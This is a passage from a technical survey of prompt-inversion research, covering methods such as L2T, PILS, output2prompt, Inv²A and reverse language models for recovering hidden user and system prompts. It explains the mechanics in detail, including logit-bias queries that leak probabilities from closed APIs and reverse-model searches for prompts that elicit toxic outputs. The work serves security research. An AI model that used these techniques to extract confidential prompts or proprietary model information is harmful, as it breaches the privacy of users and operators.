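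These figures somewhat overstate how well the requests work, because the researchers picked the best request for each test set after seeing the scores. The average request recovered only 5% of Instructions-2M prompts. Against the chat version, none of the 20 requests recovered any prompt exactly.

L2T's mistakes were often plausible questions with the wrong details. One prompt included the publication date of John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* and a question about whether he must have won the Nobel Prize that year. L2T returned a similar question about *The Catcher in the Rye*, with that book's correct date and the Pulitzer Prize instead of the Nobel.

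To measure this weakness, the researchers put personal details into ordinary prompts. Their inverter for the base model recovered 76% to 87% of country names, depending on where the details came from, but only 3% to 6% of first names and about 1% of surnames. It reconstructed an arithmetic problem about someone called Qahtani buying bread as one about Sally buying candy and chips.

They also trained a model to correct the inverter's guesses by comparing the probabilities each guess produced with the observed ones. This approach had worked for Morris on text embeddings, but it didn't help here. BLEU fell from 58.7 after one round of correction to 56.4 after five.

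### Inferring probabilities through logit bias

L2T needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary. When Carlini, Paleka and colleagues wrote *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they knew of no commercial model whose API returned all of these probabilities. Users can still recover them if the API lets them add a bias to a token's logit, because the smallest bias that makes a token the most likely equals the gap between its logit and the top token's.

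Morris and colleagues find the gap by binary search. Suppose it is 2.3. Biases of 1 and 2 change nothing, but a bias of 4 puts the token on top, so the gap is between 2 and 4. Biases of 3 and 2.5 also put it on top, while 2.25 doesn't. After these six queries, the gap is known to be between 2.25 and 2.5, and each further query halves the range.

After repeating this for every token, they negate each gap and use softmax to turn the list into probabilities.

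An attacker could also sample many replies and count how often each token comes up. In a test on a simulated API, this took more queries than binary search to give useful results, because most tokens are so improbable that they almost never come up.

If the API also returns the logprobs of the five most probable tokens, the attacker doesn't have to search at all. They add the same large bias B to four tokens, which then appear in the top five together with the usual top token, R. The bias changes the sum that softmax divides by, but that sum is the same for all five tokens and cancels out when one logprob is subtracted from another:

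ℓ_i − ℓ_R = log p′_i − log p′_R − B

Here p′ is a probability after the bias is added. Suppose the bias on token i is 20 and the API returns log probabilities of −0.1 for i and −2.6 for R. The difference is 2.5, and subtracting the bias gives −17.5, so token i's original logit is 17.5 below R's.

Carlini and colleagues measured how many queries such methods take and how precise the results are. The last column below scales their figures up to a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

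| What the API returns | Method | Bits of precision | Queries per logit | Queries for 100,000 logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top token | Binary search | 7.2 | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Top token | Testing several tokens at once | 18.0 | 3.7 | 370,000 |
| Top five logprobs | Comparison with the top token | 23.0 | 0.25 | 25,000 |

Working at the same time, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) arrived at the same method for top-five logprobs in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They found that OpenAI's API could give slightly different probabilities for a repeated query, perhaps because it ran copies of the model on different hardware. Allowing for this raised their estimate of the calls needed from 25,000 to 133,000. Even 25,000 calls are a lot for one hidden prompt, and they yield the probabilities for only one generation step.

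### Why a few thousand logprobs are enough

Nazir and colleagues presented a more efficient and accurate method, prompt inversion from logprob sequences (PILS), at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025. It works because a small fraction of a language model's logprobs determines all the others.

The redundancy comes from the last step of the model's computation, ℓ = Wh. Let D be the number of entries in the hidden state h, and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary. W has one row w_i for each token i, and that token's logit is w_i · h. The prompt affects h but not W, so every possible list of logits is a weighted sum of the same D columns of W and lies in a D-dimensional subspace of the V-dimensional space.

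An API normally returns logprobs, which also involve the softmax sum:

log p_i = w_i · h − log Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

The sum depends on h in a complicated way, but it is the same for every token. Subtracting the logprob of a fixed reference token r removes it:

log p_i − log p_r = (w_i − w_r) · h

This is called the additive log-ratio transform. Applying it to D tokens other than r gives a vector z = Ah, where A is a D × D matrix with rows w_i − w_r. If the rows of A are linearly independent, A has an inverse and h = A⁻¹z. Since the hidden state h determines the logprobs of all V tokens, these D + 1 logprobs, including the reference token's, contain as much information as the full set.

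In the three-token vocabulary from earlier, suppose the hidden state h is a single number and the rows of W are 2.5 for "Paris", 1.5 for "France" and 0.5 for "a". If h is 2, the logits are 5, 3 and 1, as before. With "a" as the reference token, the log-ratio is 4 for "Paris" and 2 for "France". If another prompt makes h equal to 3, the log-ratios are 6 and 3. The log-ratio for "France" is always half the log-ratio for "Paris", so the logprobs of "Paris" and "a" are enough to work out the logprob of "France".

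An attacker without the model's weights doesn't know A, so can't calculate h. But A is the same for every prompt, so an inverter can learn to work from z directly. Some tokens' rows are almost combinations of other tokens' rows, which makes A nearly impossible to invert. Nazir and colleagues avoid this by choosing D + 100 tokens at random.

OpenAI hasn't published D for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but anyone with enough full outputs can estimate it by counting how many are linearly independent. Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 outputs and found that the count levelled off between 4,600 and 4,650. They suspect the true value is 4,096, since D is usually a power of two and faulty outputs would have inflated the count. Carlini and colleagues also measured D, and OpenAI confirmed their result but asked them not to publish it.

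By the higher estimate, PILS needs about 4,600 logprobs for each generation step of GPT-3.5 Turbo, while L2T needs all 100,277. With top-five logprobs and logit bias, PILS takes about 1,150 queries per step and L2T about 25,000. An attacker could collect 21 steps for PILS with fewer logprobs than L2T needs for one.

The compression seems to lose no information that L2T could use. With only one step, PILS exactly recovered 27.0% of test prompts from base Llama 2, compared with 26.6% for L2T.

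By the argument above, 10,000 logprobs should be more than enough, yet Morris and colleagues had found that L2T needed almost the whole distribution. In their smaller experiment, keeping only the 1,000 most probable tokens cut BLEU from 38.5 to 21.4, even though those tokens held 98% of the probability on average. Keeping 10,000 still gave only 30.7. The likely explanation is that the 10,000 most probable tokens differ from prompt to prompt, so the inverter in effect has to handle a different matrix A each time, whereas PILS uses the same tokens throughout.

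### Why more generation steps help

*Stealing Secret Prompts With 3× Accuracy* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes the size of the inverter's input as the main bottleneck in earlier work. L2T turns one generation step into 42 pseudo-embeddings, so 16 steps would take 672, and a model with a larger vocabulary would need more. In PILS, a small network turns the compressed logprobs from each step into a single vector for T5, so 16 steps take only 16 positions. Training still took about a week on four graphics processors, and the compressed logprobs for 2 million prompts, with 16 steps each, take up more than 500 gigabytes.

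The later steps of a greedily decoded reply help a great deal in recovering the prompt, because models tend to repeat or paraphrase their prompts. A prompt word that barely affects the first token's probabilities can strongly affect those at a later step, when the model is about to repeat it. In principle, the later steps add no information, because the first hidden state almost surely identifies the prompt, and the prompt determines the rest of the reply.

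In one example from Nazir and colleagues, the prompt was "Tell me about a time you felt afraid". Llama 2 Chat replied that it was just an AI, without personal experiences or emotions, including fear. The inverter recovered much of the prompt within a few steps, but it recovered "afraid" only when the reply reached "fear". The connection is sometimes less obvious. For example, the inverter could recover "felt" when the model produced "have".

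The table below gives the share of prompts to Llama 2 Chat that each inverter recovered exactly. Alpaca Code contains programming requests, and Anthropic HH contains prompts from conversations that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. Neither is part of the training data. Output2prompt is an inverter from 2024 that uses only text.

| Inverter | Steps in training | Steps in testing | Instructions-2M | Alpaca Code | Anthropic HH |
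|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | 1 | 1 | 17.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| L2T, tuned for Llama 2 Chat | 1 | 1 | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| Output2prompt | Text only | Text only | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| PILS | 1 | 1 | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| PILS | 16 | 16 | 40.5% | 23.4% | 6.6% |
| PILS | 16 | 32 | 45.4% | 56.7% | 9.9% |
| PILS | 32 | 32 | 47.0% | 59.6% | 11.9% |
| PILS | 32 | 64 | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

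At its best, PILS recovered 51% of the Instructions-2M prompts, up from the previous best of 23%. Recovery rose from 17% to 60% on programming requests and from 7% to 13% on Anthropic HH. With a single step, PILS did little or no better than L2T, so nearly all of the improvement must come from the additional steps.

An inverter trained on 16 steps also did better when given 32 in testing. The gain was 33 percentage points on programming requests, but only 5 on Instructions-2M and 3 on Anthropic HH. This surprised Nazir and colleagues, who suggest that it works because T5 had already learned to process longer sequences and encodes the distance between positions rather than their absolute numbers, so steps beyond the sixteenth are not entirely new to it. The benefit eventually levels off, and an inverter trained on a single step does not improve with more.

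Programming requests may gain so much because of how Llama 2 Chat begins its answers. In reply to "Write a Python script to find the average of numbers stored in an array", it wrote "Sure! Here is a simple Python script" and then restated the task almost word for word. If each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the first 16 tokens stop just before "an array". With 32 steps, the inverter receives the whole restatement.

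### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

An inverter learns both how to interpret probabilities and which prompts are common, so its training set acts as the prior in Bayes' rule. The one-step results suggest that it relies heavily on this prior. PILS recovered 24% of prompts from the same collection as its training data, but only 3% of programming requests and 1.5% of Anthropic HH prompts. L2T's errors also fit this explanation. It replaced rare names with common ones, and its guesses for Anthropic HH prompts averaged 39.5 tokens, while the real prompts averaged 17.9.

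With 64 steps, however, PILS did better on programming requests than on prompts like those it was trained on, which shouldn't happen if unfamiliarity were the main obstacle. An inverter seems to depend less on its prior when the reply restates the request. The programming requests may also not be very unfamiliar, since Instructions-2M contains about 41,000 coding instructions from another dataset.

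Anthropic HH prompts, many of which ask for something harmful, remained difficult. When one asked for the best way to kill a human being, Llama 2 Chat began with "I cannot fulfill your request" and didn't mention the subject for more than 20 words. Many other harmful requests could get the same opening, so the early steps of such a reply give little information about the question. The prompts' unfamiliarity can't fully explain the difficulty, because the 16-step inverter for base Llama 2, tested with 32 steps, recovered 35% of them, compared with 10% for the chat version.

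These test sets therefore can't separate the effects of unfamiliar prompts and uninformative replies. A better test would compare common and rare prompts that the model restates equally clearly. For now, the 60% figure shows what is possible with short requests that the model restates. We shouldn't expect the same for arbitrary prompts, and recovery was much worse for system prompts.

### Work since PILS

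PILS still appears to be the most accurate trained inverter that uses logprobs. Nazir and colleagues thought it could be much improved, and suggested training on more steps, using a bigger inverter and enlarging the small network that prepares its input. Since then, researchers have mostly turned to other kinds of output, perhaps because fewer companies now return logprobs. Nikolaou and colleagues use hidden states, while Ye and colleagues and Suhail and colleagues use text.

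Skapars and colleagues also use logits, but they search for the prompt instead of training an inverter. Their method recovered natural text of up to 17 tokens and found four times as many exact matches as the strongest earlier method. It worked on models with up to 3 billion parameters.

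## How much can be recovered from text alone?

Someone who sees only a model's text lacks the probabilities that L2T and PILS rely on. Several replies to the same prompt partly make up for this. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) gives an example in which Llama 2 Chat answered three times when asked whether solar energy, wind energy or coal was a nonrenewable resource.

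All three replies gave coal as the answer. One began "Of the options given", which shows that the question was multiple choice. Another answered "(D) Coal", although the prompt had no letters and only three options. Comparing the replies helps distinguish what the prompt contained from what the model made up. But none of them mentions solar or wind energy, so even all three together don't reveal the other options.

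### Combining 64 replies

Zhang and colleagues' inverter, output2prompt, normally works from 64 replies to the same hidden prompt. Like L2T, it is a version of T5-base, but its input is ordinary text, which T5 was already trained to process.

Encoding all the replies together takes a lot of computation because every token in a standard encoder attends to every other token. If each reply has 64 tokens, the 64 replies have 4,096 tokens in total and require about 16.8 million comparisons. Output2prompt encodes each reply separately, which takes only about 262,000 comparisons, and places the resulting vectors end to end. The decoder can attend to all of them as it writes the prompt, so it can still combine clues from different replies.

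Encoding the replies separately lowers accuracy slightly. It recovered 21% of test prompts exactly, compared with 25% for a version with full attention. But with 16 replies per prompt, separate encoding cut memory use from 29.6 to 7.4 gigabytes and made training four times as fast.

Zhang and colleagues trained output2prompt on 30,000 prompts from Instructions-2M, which took four hours on one graphics processor. L2T used about 2 million prompts. Output2prompt used 64 replies to each prompt, or 1.92 million in total, so the reduction in training data is smaller than the difference in prompts. The main advantage is that an attacker needs far fewer realistic prompts to train on.

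The table shows results from two inverters, one trained on replies from the base version of Llama 2 7B and the other on replies from the chat version. The researchers used the chat-trained inverter for all the other rows.

| Target model | Test prompts | Exact match | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (base) | Instructions-2M | 41.0% | 67.7 | 83.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat | Instructions-2M | 21.1% | 56.8 | 79.5 |
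| GPT-3.5 | Instructions-2M | 9.0% | 33.4 | 61.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Instructions-2M | 7.0% | 32.4 | 61.0 |
| Gemma 2B | Instructions-2M | 6.1% | 31.0 | 57.7 |
| Llama 2 Chat | Unnatural Instructions | About 0 | 4.4 | 36.0 |
| Llama 2 Chat | ShareGPT | About 0 | 2.5 | 29.5 |

On the base model, output2prompt recovered 41% of prompts exactly, against 28.5% for L2T in the same comparison. On the chat model, the later PILS inverter by Nazir and colleagues did much better than output2prompt. The inverter also worked to some extent on models it hadn't seen in training, which L2T can't easily do because its input length depends on the target model's vocabulary.

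Unfamiliar prompts reduced output2prompt's accuracy more than unfamiliar models did. It recovered almost none of the wording of prompts in ShareGPT, a collection that people shared from their own ChatGPT conversations. Further training on at most 100 ShareGPT prompts raised its BLEU score there to only 7.5. On Unnatural Instructions, a collection written by a language model, further training on at most 100 of its prompts raised the score to 29.5.

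Before the further training, the method succeeded on 63% of Unnatural Instructions prompts and 44% of ShareGPT prompts. A recovery counts as a success when GPT-4o judges that the true and recovered prompts would probably produce similar outputs. Both rates are below the success rate of more than 75% that Zhang and colleagues claim for new collections of prompts.

Accuracy barely improved beyond 64 replies per test prompt, and using 256 raised BLEU only from 56.8 to 57.7. The replies also have to differ from one another. The main results used a temperature of 1.5, and lowering it to 1 cut BLEU to 45.

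### Using the target model as the decoder

Ye and colleagues developed Inv²A, a method that uses the target model itself to write the recovered prompt. It assumes that different replies to the same prompt share a meaning, so an encoder should be able to give them similar representations. It also assumes that a model that has learned to produce replies from prompts has learned much of what it needs to recover prompts from replies, so a prompt turned into a reply and back should come out much the same.

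To test the second assumption, the researchers measured how well GPT-2 could predict a prompt from its reply. It did worse when they replaced some of the reply's words with synonyms or random words, and better after they trained it to predict replies from prompts more confidently. These results fit the assumption, but altering the reply would hinder almost any inverter. GPT-2 also recovers prompts poorly on its own. When the researchers fed its replies straight back into it, the text it wrote matched the prompts with a BLEU score of only 4.75.

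Inv²A therefore adds an encoder, and recovers a prompt in three steps.

1. The encoder half of T5-base turns the reply into a sequence of vectors. If there are several replies, it encodes each one separately, as output2prompt does.
2. A linear layer converts these vectors into the form of the target model's token embeddings.
3. The target model reads the converted vectors as if they were text and writes out the prompt. Its weights never change.

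Training has two stages, one for each assumption. The first, alignment, teaches the encoder to give similar vectors to replies that came from the same prompt. For a reply y and another reply y⁺ to the same prompt, the encoder tries to reduce

loss = −log [ exp(sim(y, y⁺)/τ) / Σ_y′ exp(sim(y, y′)/τ) ]

Here sim measures how similar two replies' vectors are, τ is a constant, and the sum covers y⁺ and the replies to other prompts. Suppose τ is 1, and y's similarity is 2 with y⁺ and 1 and 0 with two replies to other prompts. The fraction is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72 + 1), or about 0.67, and the loss is 0.41. If training raises the similarity with y⁺ to 4, the loss falls to 0.07.

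The second stage, reinforcement, trains the system to write the correct prompt from a reply. Because the linear layer starts with random weights, the researchers first trained it alone on a fifth of the data. They then trained it together with the encoder on the rest.

Inv²A was tested on nine datasets, mostly with Llama 2 7B Chat as the target model. Eight contained user prompts, and the attacker saw one reply to each prompt. On these eight, Inv²A had an average BLEU score of 41.8, compared with 35.3 for output2prompt, and recovered 10.4% of prompts exactly, compared with 4.0%. It matched output2prompt's performance with 20% to 30% of the training data.

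The paper reports an average gain of 4.77 BLEU points over the best baseline. This is the mean of a 6.44-point gain on eight datasets of user prompts and a 3.09-point gain on one dataset of system prompts, so the system-prompt dataset counts as much as the other eight together. If all nine datasets counted equally, the gain would be about 6.1 points.

Inv²A requires white-box access because the attacker has to run the target model on vectors that don't correspond to any text. This rules out closed models such as OpenAI's. In one of the paper's tests, however, replacing the target model with Qwen2, a different open-weight model, as the decoder lowered BLEU only from 35.2 to 33.4. This suggests that most of the benefit may come from having a capable language model write the prompt, whether or not it is the target. An attacker could do that without the target's weights if they could collect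 enough replies for training.

The encoder matters much more than the alignment stage. Skipping the alignment stage lowered the BLEU score by only 1.3 points. Without the encoder, the target model scored 1.3 when given four solved examples and 26.5 when trained directly to invert its own replies.

### Guessing a prompt and checking it

A general-purpose chatbot can also guess the prompt behind a reply, and anyone can test the guess by running it as a prompt. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (Li and Klabjan, 2024) uses this idea to search for the original prompt. The search needs only five replies and requires no training or access to model weights. In the paper's experiments, GPT-3.5 generated all the guesses.

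1. GPT-3.5 reads the five replies and proposes five candidate prompts.
2. The search runs each candidate once and compares the new reply with each of the five observed replies. It uses ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words two texts share. The candidate's score is halfway between its average and its highest ROUGE-1.
3. For each candidate, GPT-3.5 describes how the new reply differs from the observed ones and revises the candidate to reduce the differences.
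4. The search scores the revised candidates and uses them to replace weaker ones. After five rounds, it returns the candidate with the highest score.

Suppose a candidate's reply has ROUGE-1 scores of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 against the observed replies. The average is 0.4 and the highest is 0.5, so the candidate scores 0.45. Li and Klabjan include the highest score because a good candidate may produce a reply close to one of the observed replies but unlike the rest. They compare the method to a genetic algorithm because it keeps the highest-scoring candidates, but GPT-3.5 revises them rather than relying on random mutation.

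Recovering one prompt takes about 230 queries. That makes the search cheaper than training output2prompt unless someone wants to recover many thousands of prompts.

The evidence for the search's accuracy is thin. Li and Klabjan used three sets of 100 prompts, and their main comparison reports only cosine similarity, which scores poor guesses too highly. On one set, the recovered prompts averaged 90.1 out of 100 with one of OpenAI's embedding models and 71.2 with another. The search beat output2prompt by an average of 6.2% on replies from Llama 2 Chat and 10.9% on replies from GPT-3.5. The GPT-3.5 comparison favours the search because output2prompt was trained on Llama 2's replies.

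The search worked best on maths problems, since models often repeat the question before solving it. It did worst on prompts that restrict the reply. One such prompt was an instruction to draw whatever object the user named, using only text characters and no explanation. All five replies were the same drawing of a cat, and the search returned a request to draw that cat.

Earlier methods also relied on a chatbot's guesses. *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2024) first predicts whether the hidden prompt asks a plain question, assigns the model a role, or includes worked examples, and then adjusts a draft prompt to fit. DORY (2024) also starts from a draft, which it corrects using words that the target model produced with high confidence, on the theory that they reflect the prompt. DORY isn't strictly a text-only method, because it needs the logprob of each token in the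 reply.

### Matching the reply or matching the prompt

A search that compares replies can succeed without finding the original prompt. In an example from Li and Klabjan, the original prompt asked for start-up ideas. Given one reply, GPT-3.5 guessed a prompt that mentioned customer service, data analytics and cybersecurity, all of which came from the reply. Given five replies, it left them out, presumably because they weren't in every reply.

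The problem is worse with prompts people actually use. In *On the Effectiveness of Prompt Stealing Attacks on In-The-Wild Prompts*, Tan, Shen and colleagues used 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. These average 77 words, compared with 14 in Alpaca, a dataset common in this research. Three existing methods, including DORY, scored between 0.16 and 0.21 on these prompts using METEOR, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1 that counts matching words and gives some credit for synonyms.

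Tan and colleagues then built a method in which a language model repeatedly criticizes and revises its guess. It raised the best score for recovered prompts from 0.207 to 0.253. The score for the replies those prompts produced rose much more, from 0.323 to 0.440, often because the model copied details from the original reply into its guess. They consider this a fundamental difficulty, because an attacker can't tell which details the prompt's author asked for and which the original model chose.

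Someone who only wants similar results may not need the original prompt. Li and Klabjan inferred prompts from marketing plans, video game designs and song lyrics, then adapted them to new subjects. In a blind comparison, text generated from the adapted prompts won 66 of 84 votes against text made from standard templates. This doesn't show that the inferred prompts matched the originals.

Text is often enough to recover what somebody asked about, but much less often their exact wording. The results for Inv²A show the same gap. GPT-4o rated 74% of its recovered user prompts as close enough in meaning to the original, but only 10% matched it exactly.

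### A constraint that leaves no trace

Suppose the hidden prompt is "Suggest a name for my new bakery in Leeds. Avoid the word sweet." The model replies, "For a new bakery in Leeds, how about The Golden Crust?" An inverter returns "Suggest a name for a new bakery in Leeds." This paraphrases the request well but leaves out the ban on "sweet". Its token F1 is 73 if each word counts as one token. Nothing in the reply points to the ban, since the model could easily have suggested The Golden Crust without it.

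More replies can make the ban detectable. Suppose the model would use "sweet" in 20% of its replies without the ban, and the ban changes nothing else. By Bayes' rule, each reply without the word multiplies the odds of a ban by 1/0.8, or 1.25. If the odds of this ban start at 1 to 10,000, they change as follows.

| Replies without "sweet" | Odds multiplied by | Odds of a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1 to 8,000 |
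| 5 | 3.05 | 1 to 3,300 |
| 64 | 1.6 million | 160 to 1 |

With 64 replies, the evidence is strong, but an inverter has to detect that a word is missing. Li and Klabjan's search could in principle do this, because a recovered prompt without the ban would sometimes produce a name containing "sweet", but one extra word would barely change the ROUGE-1 score. If the prompt had banned a word that the model would almost never use for a bakery, such as "asphalt", even 64 replies would reveal almost nothing about the ban.

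Some instructions have no effect until the user does something specific. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as a historian, but to become a futuristic technologist if the user types "CHANGE". Someone who doesn't know the keyword will see only the historian's replies, however many they collect.

### Strong general models as guessers

General models have become better at guessing prompts, even without training for the task. Ye and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o four solved examples and had them guess the user prompts in their eight datasets. GPT-3.5 had a BLEU score of 15.5, and GPT-4o scored 26.8. GPT-4o recovered 4.3% of the prompts exactly, slightly more than output2prompt, which had been trained on thousands of similar prompts.

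GPT-4o did relatively better on unfamiliar prompts. Using Llama 2 13B's replies to the Anthropic HH prompts, Ye and colleagues measured BLEU scores of 12.4 for output2prompt, 29.6 for GPT-4o and 30.4 for Inv²A. A model with broad knowledge of what people ask seems to depend less on having seen similar prompts in training.

*PRISM* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.5 could list the instructions in a prompt after reading only the reply. The replies came from Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller open-weight model, and another model judged how many of the true instructions each list covered. GPT-5.5 recovered 92% of the instructions for plain requests and 44% for prompts with constraints on role, style, format or topic.

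Even these figures are somewhat inflated. GPT-5.5 often listed far more instructions than the plain requests contained, which gave it more chances to include the right ones. It also had a perfect score for not inventing instructions, but the judge accepted any instruction that fitted the reply, so mistaking the replying model's own choices for instructions would not have lowered that score.

Gressel and colleagues also trained a model, PRISM, to recover the instructions from Qwen's hidden states as it wrote the end of its reply. PRISM recovered 76% of the instructions in the constrained prompts. They then recomputed the hidden states without letting the reply's tokens attend to the prompt, so any information about the instructions had to come from the reply itself. PRISM's score fell to 48%, close to GPT-5.5's 44%. The researchers caution that PRISM had not been trained on hidden states of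 this kind, so the drop may overstate how much information was lost. Still, the similar scores suggest that many of these constraints are hard to detect from the text, even for a strong model.

*Reading Between the Lines* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) tested a related skill, guessing a question from its answer, on text written by people. In the study, 55 participants thought of questions and wrote short answers by hand, producing 335 texts that no model could have seen in training. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's guesses got a perfect similarity score for 30 of the questions, about 9%. Its average similarity score was 71 out of 100, and the later Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 75.

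The paper reports that the models did better than people, but the scores may not be comparable, because it describes its human raters as choosing from three possible questions while the models had to write their own. A more useful finding for prompt inversion is that Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's stated confidence in a guess correlated only weakly (0.25) with the guess's similarity to the true question.

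### Lessons from the 2024 Kaggle contest

In 2024, the data science competition site Kaggle ran a contest called LLM Prompt Recovery. Google's language model Gemma had rewritten a set of texts according to hidden instructions, such as turning a passage into a sea shanty. Contestants saw each text before and after the rewrite and had to recover the instruction. The organizers scored each guess by its embedding similarity to the real instruction, raised to a power so that mediocre guesses would score lower.

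Generic answers still did well. A contestant reports in *Solution Summary* that submitting the same sentence for every text scored 0.63 on the public part of the test. The sentence, which was vague and barely grammatical, began "Please improve this text using the writing style" and went on to ask for the same meaning in a different tone. *Silver Medal in Kaggle Competition*, by a member of a team that finished in the top 3.4%, gives that team's score as 0.657 and puts the winners 0.059 higher, at 0.716. The single repeated sentence therefore scored about 88% as much as the best entry.

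The contest's design helped the sentence succeed. About 2,000 people could each make five submissions a day, and the results showed them which generic wordings scored well. The organizers also supplied only one worked example, so contestants had little idea what the hidden instructions were like. *Solution Summary* identifies a poor choice of measure and the lack of data for checking solutions as the problems. The silver-medal team had trained a model for the task but also experimented with adding generic prompts to its answers to raise the score.

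The contest is weak evidence about how well anyone can recover prompts, because much of the effort went into exploiting the measure.

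## What can a language model trained in reverse do?

A reverse language model can learn from text alone, while inverters such as output2prompt learn from pairs of prompts and replies. Given a reply, the reverse model can write backward one token at a time to produce text that might have come before it.

Training a reverse model requires almost no change to the standard method. Developers split the text into tokens, reverse their order, and train a standard left-to-right model on the result. Suhail and colleagues point out that the reversal has to come after tokenization, because reversing the letters or words first can produce different tokens. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosts a small reverse model with a few lines of sample code. The code reverses the tokens of "but I told him, the cheese was the best", runs the ordinary generation function, and reverses the result.

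### The chain rule works in both directions

The chain rule of probability lets one write the probability of a text as a product over its tokens in either order:

P(x_1, …, x_n) = Π_i P(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) = Π_i P(x_i | x_{i+1}, …, x_n)

*Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) illustrates this with a language made up of the 81 products of two digits from 1 to 9. For the text "3 × 4 = 12", a forward model that has learned the language gives each factor a probability of 1/9, after which the result is certain. A backward model starts with the final 2, and 12 of the 81 products end in 2. Four of those equal 12, and one of those four has 4 as its second factor, so the first factor must be 3.

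Forward: 1/9 × 1/9 × 1 × 1 = 1/81

Backward: 12/81 × 4/12 × 1/4 × 1 = 1/81

The uncertainty falls on different tokens in each direction, but the total is the same. Perfect forward and reverse models would therefore have the same loss, which is the average of −ln(probability) over all tokens.

Papadopoulos and colleagues trained pairs of models that were identical except that one predicted the next token and the other predicted the previous one. The backward model usually had a slightly higher loss.

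| Parameters | English, forward loss | English, backward | French, forward loss | French, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 million | 4.599 | −0.33% | 4.525 | +0.15% |
| 55.6 million | 3.416 | +0.26% | 3.293 | +1.64% |
| 162 million | 3.081 | +0.49% | 2.979 | +2.07% |
| 405 million | 2.880 | +0.76% | 2.788 | +2.65% |

The gap also grew when the models could read more text at once, and larger models showed it in all 11 languages tested. But the gap is small. For the largest English pair, it is 0.022 per token, so the backward model assigns a typical ten-token text about 80% of the probability that the forward model does. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, Claude Shannon found a similar pattern in people in 1951. Guessing the previous letter felt much harder to them than guessing the next one, but their scores were only slightly worse.

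The chain rule guarantees that both directions contain the same information, but one direction can still be harder to learn. To show this, Papadopoulos and colleagues trained models on strings of two primes below 100,000 followed by their product. A model has to multiply when it reads these strings forward and factor when it reads them backward. A perfect model would have a total loss of 17.6 per string in either direction. The forward model reached 22.2 and the backward model 30.2. After reading the product, the backward model inferred less than one bit about the larger prime, even though the product determines it.

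Ordinary prose contains little factoring, so the paper offers a looser explanation for natural language. People have to learn from each other, which favours languages where later words depend on earlier ones in simple ways, and the reverse of a simple relation is usually more complicated. The researchers tested this idea only on artificial languages.

*LEDOM* (Yin, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also reports a higher final loss in reverse. It attributes this to the text before a token being more informative about it than the text after. But by the chain rule, the average uncertainty per token over a whole text is the same in both directions, so the difference must come from what a model of limited size can learn.

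Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) found almost no gap. In *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models*, they trained a model with the architecture of Llama 2 7B from scratch on text in both directions, and the two loss curves nearly coincided. More than half of the texts were easier to predict backward, especially books and academic papers. These results may be compatible with those of Papadopoulos and colleagues, since a gap of less than 1% is hard to see on a loss curve. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that GPT-2 models trained backward on neuroscience papers predicted text less well than forward ones at all three sizes, but did about as well on a neuroscience test. The direction of training by itself doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle to prompt inversion.

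### What usually comes before "Paris"

A more serious problem is that a reverse model trained on natural text estimates what usually precedes a passage, which may be very different from what would make one particular target model produce it. Bayes' rule shows where the two differ. A perfect reverse model of natural text computes

p_text(x|y) ∝ p_text(y|x) p_text(x)

while prompt inversion needs

p(x|y) ∝ p_target(y|x) p_user(x)

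Here p_text(y|x) is the probability that y follows x in ordinary writing, and p_target(y|x) is the probability that the target model replies to x with y. The priors differ too, because people type things into a chatbot that they would rarely write in an article.

Suppose the output is "Paris" and there are two candidate prompts, which for simplicity have equal priors. The probabilities are invented.

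| Candidate | Chance that "Paris" follows in ordinary text | Reverse model's estimate | Chance that the target replies "Paris" | Estimate after re-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She spent her honeymoon in" | 0.05 | 83% | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| "What is the capital of France?" | 0.01 | 17% | 0.60 | 99.8% |

The reverse model ranks the honeymoon sentence higher because sentences like it often end in the name of a city, while a quiz question on a web page is often followed by a list of choices or the next question instead of the answer. A chat model, by contrast, answers the quiz question but would probably respond to the unfinished sentence by asking what the user wants.

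Re-scoring corrects this by running each candidate through the target model and ranking the candidates by how likely the target is to reply "Paris". It can only reorder the candidates it receives, so it fails if the reverse model never proposes the right question. It also can't separate questions that the target is equally likely to answer with "Paris". Someone who sees only the target's text, not its probabilities, can compare replies instead, as Li and Klabjan do in their search.

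A reverse model can therefore supply useful candidates even when it ranks them wrongly. Nando Tezoh and colleagues, for example, use one to choose the starting point for their sampler. Another remedy is to train on text from the target itself. PTP does this, as do the investigator models in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025).

### Searching for prompts that cause failures

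In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors Using Reverse Language Models*, Pfau, Infanger and colleagues (2023) appear to have been the first to use a reverse model to find prompts that make another model fail, a form of output-conditioned search. They trained a reverse model with 160 million parameters and used it on Pythia-160m, a forward model of the same size.

The method starts from a toxic statement and looks for text that could come before it. It uses beam search, which builds a text one token at a time and keeps only the few most promising versions at each step. The reverse model guides the search toward plausible text, and the goal is to find a prompt that makes Pythia very likely to produce the statement. This addresses the problem in the "Paris" example, because whether a prompt works depends on Pythia's own probabilities.

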